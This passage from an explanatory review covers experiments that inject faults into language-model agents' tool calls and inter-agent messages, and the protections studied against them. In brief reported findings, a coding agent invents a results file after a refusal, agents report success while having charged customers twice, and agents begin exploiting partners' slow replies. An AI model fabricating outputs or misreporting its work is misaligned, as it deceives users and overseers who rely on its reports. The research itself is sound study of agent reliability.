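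A simpler safeguard stopped the robot whenever images were too old or repeated, which was too strict for ordinary delays. When both cameras were always three frames late, π0 succeeded in 76.2% of episodes without protection and in none with this safeguard. ActFovea corrected for the delay and raised success to 86.0%.

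## Failed and corrupted tool results in language-model agents

A language-model agent with a failed tool usually has more options than a robot with frozen cameras, whose best option may be to stop. The agent can repeat the call, change it, try another tool or tell the user. The right choice depends on the fault, which the agent has to identify from text alone.

### How an agent reads a tool result

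Suppose a user asks an agent whether a shop has enough lamps to fill an order for 40.

1. The agent's software sends the model the question and a description of each tool, including the arguments it accepts.
2. The model outputs a structured request that names the stock-checking tool and the product code.
3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
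5. The model outputs another tool call or an answer.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation. If a shop's stock service is down, the model's input may contain the words "503 Service Unavailable". If the service reports 400 lamps when the shop has 4, the input looks exactly like a correct result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a tool server flag a result as an error, but a server that doesn't detect the mistake won't set the flag.

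### Four faults in 24 tasks

Kraishan injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The simulated environments included a file system, a travel service and a share-trading account. Three of the four faults were explicit: a timeout, a tool reported as unavailable, and a rejected call, as if the tool's developer had renamed a parameter. The fourth was silent, meaning that the call succeeded but the injector altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

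The six models came from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with one model from each that reasons at length before it answers and one that doesn't. The experiment had 1,920 trials, including 480 added to test a prompt.

A separate language model, which was not told whether there was a fault, judged whether each agent had treated the tool result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 85.9% of 92 trials.

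| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | At least three calls in a row to the same tool after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents appeared to notice 91.3% of explicit errors overall and 58.8% of silent corruptions. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had worked, so some of these detections were probably false alarms. If false alarms are equally common in faulty trials, agents noticed about 88% of explicit errors and 44% of silent corruptions.

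Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between fault-free runs. Kraishan could analyse this fault only in trials where the agent called the affected tool, and those trials may have been harder than average. However, the renamed parameter had the same restriction and occurred at a similar point in the task, and agents recovered in 59.2% of those trials. The selection of trials therefore probably doesn't explain the drop for the missing tool.

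Silent corruption hardly changed the final states, but it can still mislead users, because the comparison covers only records in the environment and not what the agent tells the user. If a car's tank holds 50 litres and the tool returns 70, the agent can leave every record correct and still give the driver the wrong figure.

Agents often failed to recover from faults they had noticed. They recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% where they didn't, but this comparison mixes faults that differ in difficulty. Within the same type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the problem, though this link became weaker and statistically uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for which model the agent used.

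The reasoning models detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the software never ran them.

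### When the tools stay broken

Iannillo and colleagues found much greater harm with MCP-Injector, the proxy described earlier. They tested 25 tasks with two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss, three agent frameworks and three conditions: no proxy, an inactive proxy and injected faults. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the results out of 10.

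Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. Little of the drop came from unfinished runs, which counted as zero. Among tasks that agents finished both with and without faults, the score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53.

The 120-billion-parameter model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model. The larger model finished 91.1% of its faulty runs and the smaller one finished 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A modest benefit from size is still possible, and the experiment covered only one model family.

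The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost the least performance, but the statistical evidence was borderline, and agents built with one of the other two frameworks made many more tool calls and so received more faults.

The scores measure how useful the answers were, not how well the agents handled the faults. In one run, an agent told the user that its map search was unavailable, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. In another, an agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3. When no tool works, an honest agent may only be able to explain the problem, so a perfect response to the fault could still score very low.

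In their reasoning, however, the agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary, or as mistakes in the arguments they had passed to the tools, and they tried again with small changes. One model wrote that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it kept trying and never produced an answer.

### Why the two experiments differ

The main difference is how long the faults lasted. Kraishan's timeout affected one call, so a retry could succeed. In the MCP-Injector experiment, nearly every fault was permanent and affected all tools, so retrying produced the same fault.

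Kraishan's missing tool is the closest match to a permanent fault, and it was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. It is unclear how long the tool stayed missing, because Kraishan states that later calls behave normally but also describes the loss of a tool as the one fault that no retry can undo.

Gupta's ReliabilityBench results fit the same explanation. The injected faults didn't persist from one call to the next, so a retry usually worked. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete results and 93.75% with rate limits. They sometimes gave up after hitting a rate limit when they could have waited and tried again.

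*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Most tasks offer an alternative route if one tool fails. Each task has versions with explicit and silent faults, and both kinds can affect either the first call only or every call to the tool. The silent faults return values in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. The table shows success rates with the standard prompt.

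| Model | No fault | Error on first call | Permanent error | Silent fault on first call | Permanent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

When explicit errors were permanent rather than temporary, the agents' success rate fell by about 40% to just over 50%. Whether silent faults were permanent or temporary made almost no difference to success. When only the first call was corrupted, a second would have returned the correct value, but the agents usually had no signal to call again.

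Silent faults did far more damage in ToolMaze than they did to the final states in Kraishan's study, probably because the tasks are structured differently. In ToolMaze, one tool's output becomes the next tool's input, so a wrong stock count can spoil every later step. Kraishan's agents could sometimes read a wrong value without using it to change anything.

Persistence therefore explains well why explicit errors differ in their effects. For silent faults, it matters more whether the task depends on the corrupted value and whether the score includes what the agent tells the user.

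Faults can also damage the model's own reply before the agent's software reads it. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan and colleagues (2026), injects such faults. According to Woo and colleagues, these faults lowered the share of tasks that agents completed in a single attempt by up to 50 percentage points. This drop isn't directly comparable to the effect of a bad tool result, because the damaged reply may contain the next tool call.

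### Stale, contradictory and empty results

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) separated silent faults into several types. Their software records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed. They tested five agents on ten scenarios per fault. To pass, an agent had to handle the fault properly, but it didn't always have to complete the task. For example, it could report an error instead of inventing a result, or warn that a figure might be out of date.

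The first column of results combines all five agents. The other two come from a separate test in which the weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, ran with and without software that automatically retries failed calls.

| Fault | Five agents, passes out of 50 | Llama, passes out of 10 | Llama with retries, passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 43 | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 47 | 5 | 10 |
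| Permission denied | 44 | 3 | 10 |
| Renamed or missing field | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| Two tools disagree | 26 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result without an error | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The agents passed 92% of the scenarios in the first four rows and 48% of those in the last four. The strongest agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 68 of these 80 scenarios. Llama passed 39 in the main test. AgentCheck's published totals are higher because they also include 40 scenarios with attacks.

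In one stale-data scenario, the user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result included the year, so the agents could have detected the fault, but three of the five gave the old figure as current. The other two gave 2024 figures of about 1.43 billion.

In AgentCheck's tests, retries fixed every timeout and server error but did almost nothing for silent faults. They also fixed every denied permission, probably because AgentCheck changes only one response, so the repeated call gets the real result. In practice, a retry would rarely fix a denied permission, because asking again doesn't grant access.

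With so few scenarios per fault, small differences may be due to chance. Llama passed eight server-error scenarios in the main test but only five in the second test without retries, although both tests used the same model and scenarios.

### How the delivery of an error changes recovery

A language model can respond differently to the same error message depending on where the message appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of error. The model was supposed to repeat the call after a temporary server failure, correct the argument if the message named a bad one, and stop and tell the user if the tool refused access.

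When the software left a temporary error in the ordinary tool result, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software instead removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models almost always chose the correct action for temporary errors and bad arguments. Most models also did better with a sentence of advice, such as a statement that a retry should succeed.

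But removing the failed call made Llama models keep calling tools after a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original message and in 2% with the failed call removed. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note and advice in a new user message, the model stopped in every case.

Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software inferred each error's type from its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of errors. A version that was given the exact fault did 17 to 19 points better. A tool that labels its errors clearly could therefore be more useful than software that infers their type.

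The change had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because it alters a single decision and the final state depends on many. It helped in a small test with a coding agent whose data service refused access. The agent invented a results file in 5 of 12 runs with the original error messages, but with the new delivery it reported the refusal in all 12 and never wrote a file.

### Result checks, prompts and recovery training

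Different faults need different responses, so Babu and Agrawal built software that chooses among several. It can retry after a timeout, repair a bad argument or fetch new data to replace a stale result. On 100 tasks with injected faults, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried and 93.8% for software that made a whole new plan. The gaps were larger when each method had only one recovery attempt, with success rates of 94.0% for Babu and Agrawal's software, 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for making a new plan.

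In a further test, checking the results eliminated silent failures. However, the main experiments used predictable tools and faults, and only a smaller additional test used a live language model. Checks are harder to write for real tools whose correct answers nobody knows in advance.

Asking a model to reflect on its mistakes may not help it recover from faults. Gupta compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). A difference this large could easily occur by chance, but there is no sign that the extra step helped.

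The evidence is mixed on whether prompts help models deal with faulty tool results. Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The models detected 60.6% of silent corruptions without this instruction and 59.6% with it. Zhu and colleagues got much better results from a prompt that told models that tools might fail.

| Model | Average success over four fault types, standard prompt | With the failure prompt | Success with a silent fault on the first call, standard prompt | With the failure prompt |
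|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 42.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.4% | 46.3% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19.0% | 21.9% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.6% | 22.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |

GPT-5.5's average also rose, from 31.2% to 43.6%. The stronger models gained the most, which may partly explain why the instruction to the smaller Claude Haiku had no effect, though the prompts and tasks also differed. With the better prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 76.3% of the time when there were no faults, but far less often when there were silent faults.

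Another approach is to make silent faults explicit. When a tool result is faulty, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attach a note that identifies the problem and lists the tools available for recovery. Woo and colleagues report that this raised the success rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The method works only for problems that the software can detect.

Training may have a larger effect. PALADIN, by Vuddanti and colleagues (2025), trains agents on examples of tool failures and recoveries. Kraishan reports that it raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. The training used execution errors, so the figure is weak evidence about how well the agents would handle tool results that are wrong but plausible.

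### Actions whose confirmation is lost

Retrying a failed call is usually safe when the tool only reads data, but it can be dangerous when the tool charges a card or sends an email. If such a call times out, the action may never have happened, may have succeeded without a confirmation, or may still be in progress. The agent receives the same timeout message in all three cases.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services in 25,930 runs. The task instructions normally required the agent to perform every action exactly once, and a hidden log recorded what actually happened. The table shows how often the strongest models repeated an action.

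| What happened to the request | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress when the call timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agent could usually avoid a repeat by checking whether the action had happened. The strongest models nearly always did this, while weaker ones repeated the action in 18% of runs. Checking doesn't help if the request is still in progress:

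1. The agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the call times out.
2. The agent looks up the customer's charges and finds none.
3. It sends the request again, and the charge succeeds.
4. Ninety seconds after the first request, that one succeeds too, and the customer has paid twice.

Li proves that checking alone can't ensure that an action happens exactly once unless the maximum delay is known. An agent that never resends a request will fail whenever the first one was lost, while one that does resend will repeat the action whenever the first is delayed long enough.

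A longer wait reduces the risk but may be too slow. One test used delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours, with a median of about 9 minutes. With the distribution Li used, about 13% of delayed requests would still be in progress after an hour.

The usual way to prevent repeated actions is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request and reuses if it retries. The service carries out only one action per key. When Li made keys available for every action, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. When actions were still repeated, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it when retrying. When software attached the keys automatically, agents completed 99% of tasks without repeating an action.

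Automatic retries without this protection lowered the share of tasks completed without repeating an action from 72% to 50%. Users might not notice the repeats, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they occurred.

A key prevents a second charge, but the agent can't determine from the key alone whether the first one succeeded. Xu tested this with the lost and delayed responses described earlier. Simple software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while a version with keys, a permanent record and a check of the target system never did. Without the check, the software still never repeated an action, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any interrupted one. The full protection cut the number of operations per second to about one-seventh of the simplest version's.

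### How the tested models compare with newer ones

Most of these experiments used small or older models.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o |
| Mazumder and Lia | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters |
| Kraishan | Two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 |
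| Woo and colleagues | 13 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and five others |

Even the strongest models in the table are weaker than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked first and second in November 2026. The newest models would probably do better on many of these tests, but it is hard to predict by how much. In ToolMaze, larger models recovered from faults better, but this ability improved 3.66 times more slowly with size than ordinary task success. Even a stronger model can't tell a lost request from a delayed one if the service returns the same timeout and the same empty record for both.

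## Lost and incomplete messages between language-model agents

A language model receives a message from another agent as text in its context, much like a tool result. But if the message is lost, the model may have no sign that anyone sent it, whereas after a failed tool call it at least has a record of making the call.

Developers seldom report such faults. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributed 2.6% of the issues it studied to communication between agents, including badly formatted messages, failed connections and messages that never arrived. Like the bug reports behind MCP-Injector, this count probably misses faults that nobody noticed.

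### How a network fault becomes a message fault

Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the lower levels of the network in 3,600 runs and recorded what the receiving agent got. They found no effect on the message in 36.0% of the runs.

| Fault in the network | What the receiving agent got |
|---|---|
| Fixed delay | A late message in 58.3% of runs, a timeout in 41.7% |
| Jitter | A late message in half of runs, a timeout in the other half |
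| Corrupted packets | Mostly a normal message |
| Duplicated packets | No duplicate message |
| A retry by the sender's software | A duplicate message |

The last three rows follow from how TCP works. TCP replaces damaged packets and discards repeated ones, but it treats a second request from the sender's software as new data. A message can also arrive incomplete if the connection closes too early.

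A timeout alone isn't enough to identify the fault, because packet loss, jitter, a temporary split in the network, oversized packets, reset connections and stalled transfers all caused timeouts.

A delayed message can cause problems even if it arrives before its deadline. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues delayed one message by one second. A simple two-agent team took 1.3 seconds longer on average, and ChatDev, a larger team that writes software, took 59.2 seconds longer. ChatDev's median increase was only 6.6 seconds, and some of the increase may be run-to-run variation. Delay can also change how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), agents based on several models began to exploit the other side's slow replies without being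 told to.

### Three arrangements and three places for a fault

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave teams of agents 100 tasks in an online shop, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They used three language models and three team arrangements.

| Arrangement | Route of the information |
|---|---|
| Sequential | From a planner to a worker, then to a verifier, then to the agent that decides |
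| Flat | The same route, plus a copy of the worker's evidence sent directly to the agent that decides |
| Hierarchical | From a supervisor to a worker and back to the supervisor, which checks the evidence and decides |

Suppose the team has to find the titles of two books. A fault can hit the messages at three points:

1. **Request.** The worker receives the instruction to find the titles.
2. **Observation.** The worker opens a web page and receives its contents, perhaps several times.
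3. **Handover.** The worker passes on the titles and the evidence for them.

The main experiment used six faults. In one, the request message was lost. In the other five, the handover message was lost, missed its deadline, or was incomplete, altered or replaced by an old one.

### Failures with and without a signal

Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target. Zhou and colleagues found that the fault affected the agents' later work in 89.4% of these cases, and that the task failed in 80.2%. The failure rate ranged from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for partly missing content. In 1,457 runs, the agents succeeded even though the fault had affected their later work.

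The 80.2% includes tasks that the team would have failed anyway. It also reflects a strict definition of success, since some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. That standard makes sense if somebody has to check the answer later, but it gives a higher failure rate than scoring the answer alone.

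Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong.

| Fault | Share of failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Content partly missing at the handover | 76.2% |
| Content altered at the handover | 26.3% |
| Old message at the handover | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Handover lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the next step, but work continues after an incomplete one if the software can still read it. Only about two-thirds of all failures had complete records, so the overall share could differ somewhat.

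### Why flat teams did better

Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. This gap could be misleading if flat teams were also better at the tasks without faults. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked only at faulty runs whose matching fault-free run had succeeded. Flat teams failed 36.8% to 61.6% of these, depending on the model, and the other two arrangements failed 96.5% to 97.2%. (Some of these failures are ordinary run-to-run variation.)

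A second set of runs, with faults at all three points, shows where the advantage comes from.

| Fault | Gain in success from changing a sequential team to a flat one |
|---|---|
| Request lost | No more than 0.5 points |
| Observation lost | No more than 0.7 points |
| Observation altered | No more than 0.3 points |
| Handover lost | 66.5 points |
| Handover altered | 42.3 points |

If the request for the book titles is lost, the worker never looks for them, so a flat team has nothing to send along its second route. If the observation is wrong, both routes carry the same mistake. But when the handover is lost, the worker has already found the titles, and the direct copy still reaches the agent that decides. The second route probably helps less when the handover is altered, because that agent then receives two conflicting versions and may rely on the wrong one.

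The size of the overall advantage therefore depends on where faults occur. The main experiment put five of its six faults at the handover, where the second route helps. Weighting the five faults in the table equally gives a gain of about 22 points instead of 50. The tests also never injected faults into the direct copy, whereas a real network failure could easily affect both routes.

Teams can also recover if they get another chance to collect the information. The table shows how often teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash still completed website administration tasks that they had completed when there was no fault.

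| Arrangement | Request lost | Observation lost | Handover lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker repeatedly looks at web pages. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received no further table failed. After a lost handover, no team looked again. In the forum, software and office tasks, teams had no second chance to receive even a lost request or observation, and no matched run with either fault succeeded.

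The most harmful fault also varied from task to task. These are the failure rates of flat teams:

| Task | Content altered | Content partly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Discussion forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

The last three kinds of task required specific evidence at the end, so a task usually failed if the message lacked that evidence. In the online shop, a fault could spoil the evidence for the requested action after the agent had already completed it.

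Flat teams failed less often overall, but they failed without a signal about as often as sequential teams. In a matched set of runs with complete detection records, flat teams failed in 32.1% of runs, compared with about 95% for the others. They failed without a signal in 16.6% of all runs, compared with 17.6% for sequential teams. The second route mostly prevented failures that an operator would have noticed anyway.

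### Other studies of team arrangement

The earlier paper *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) ranked the arrangements differently, with hierarchical teams losing the least performance (5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two arrangements). However, it used the names differently. In a "hierarchical" team, one agent instructed two others that could talk to each other, while in a "flat" team, neighbouring agents talked in both directions. The faults were also mistakes in what agents wrote. Discussion can correct these but doesn't help when a message never arrives, so the two results don't conflict.

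Both fit a broader pattern in which teams are more robust when they have extra communication routes and chances to revise. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstood random agent failures better when they had more agents and more links between them. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault, including repeated messages and messages sent back to their sender. Teams that worked in repeated rounds neutralised over 40% of the faults that made teams passing work in only one direction collapse.

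### Changing the arrangement compared with changing the model

Zhou and colleagues compared the two changes on 1,408 combinations of task and fault. Switching to another of the three models rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes rescued almost entirely different runs.

The small effect is unsurprising for lost messages, because even a better model can't read a message it never received. The choice of model mattered more within flat teams, where there was still some evidence to use. The other models tested were Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. None of the three was among the strongest available, so a leading model might do more, for instance by noticing that evidence is missing and asking for it. But Jia and colleagues found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them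 more strictly.

### Resending messages and checking evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. Execution protection resends lost messages and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains what the task requires and, if it doesn't, collects the information again.

| Fault | Success without protection | Success with protection | Protection that helped |
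|---|---|---|---|
| Message lost | 0% | 100% | Execution |
| Message duplicated | 0% | 100% | Execution |
| Content partly missing | 55.6% | 100% | Evidence |
| Wrong identifier in the evidence | 50.0% | 100% | Evidence |

Of 106 unprotected failures, execution protection fixed 72 and evidence protection fixed the other 34, with no overlap, so a team needs both. In forum tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. Fault-free runs also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the protection removed all the measured harm.

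Protecting evidence with a check can be useful even when it doesn't change the success rate. In another test, flat teams without the check completed every task, but in 97.2% of runs an agent accepted incorrect evidence. Adding the check stopped agents from accepting it.

Resending corrupted evidence repeats the mistake, so the team needs a fresh observation and an intact route for sending it. The next table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with no protection and with both kinds of protection.

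| What the fault corrupted | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| The first handover | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| The first handover and the recovery messages | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
| Every route for evidence | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Evidence recovery fails when the fault also affects the replacement, which is likely if the fault is permanent, such as a program that always drops the same field. Even 18 successes in 18 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 81%, so the perfect scores don't show that recovery always works.

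The check adds little overhead if the team collects evidence again only after finding a problem. This saved two of about 13 network requests in each fault-free sequential run, compared with always collecting the evidence twice. But somebody has to specify what the evidence must contain, and a plausible wrong value could still pass the check.

A reviewing agent may catch some of those values. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an agent to review and correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

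### Locating a fault from the record of a run

An execution trace records the steps of a run, such as model calls, tool calls and messages, with their times and contents. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that records each message when one agent sends it and again when another receives it, each time with a fingerprint computed from the text. A message with no matching record of receipt was probably lost, and if the two fingerprints differ, the text changed on the way.

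Many traces record only what each agent wrote. If part of a worker's message is lost before it reaches the verifier, such a trace shows only the complete message, so the verifier appears to have made the mistake. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of also recording inputs, using 220 runs that failed for many reasons, not only message faults. With complete traces, a language model identified the responsible agent in 66% of runs and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy on the decisive step only to 33%.

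In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose injected faults. They collected 25 fault-free traces and 250 faulty ones covering ten kinds of fault. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, identified the right kind of fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the traces where the fault had a specific location, and got both right in 22%.

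Explicit faults were much easier to identify. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the right answer among its top three for 23 of 25 timeouts between agents, but for only 10 of 25 tasks sent to the wrong agent and 7 of 25 delayed messages. The injected delay was about 15 seconds, but the recorded step time also included the receiving agent's work, and the length of that work varied so much that some delayed steps took less time than the fault-free ones.

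A fault-free trace of the same task helps a model detect faults that change something measurable. For one smaller model, it raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It lowered detection of altered tool results by 5 to 15 points across the models tested. Zhang and colleagues explain that a plausible wrong result doesn't differ from the correct one in a consistent way that a model can recognise as corruption. The agents in both traces ran at temperature zero, and traces from an ordinary team of agents would differ more even without a fault.

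Knowing how a team of agents is arranged can also help in diagnosing its failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, found that teams that pass work in one direction tended to lose information at handovers, while teams with a central coordinator had more trouble with checking. When they gave a diagnosing model the team's arrangement and the usual failures for it, macro-F1 on 851 traces rose from 0.173 to 0.350 for a small model and from 0.372 to 0.399 for a stronger one.

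Each arrangement in those traces came from a single software framework, so information about that framework's usual failures may have helped the models. On a separate set of injected faults with more varied teams, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and the stronger one from 0.320 to 0.356.
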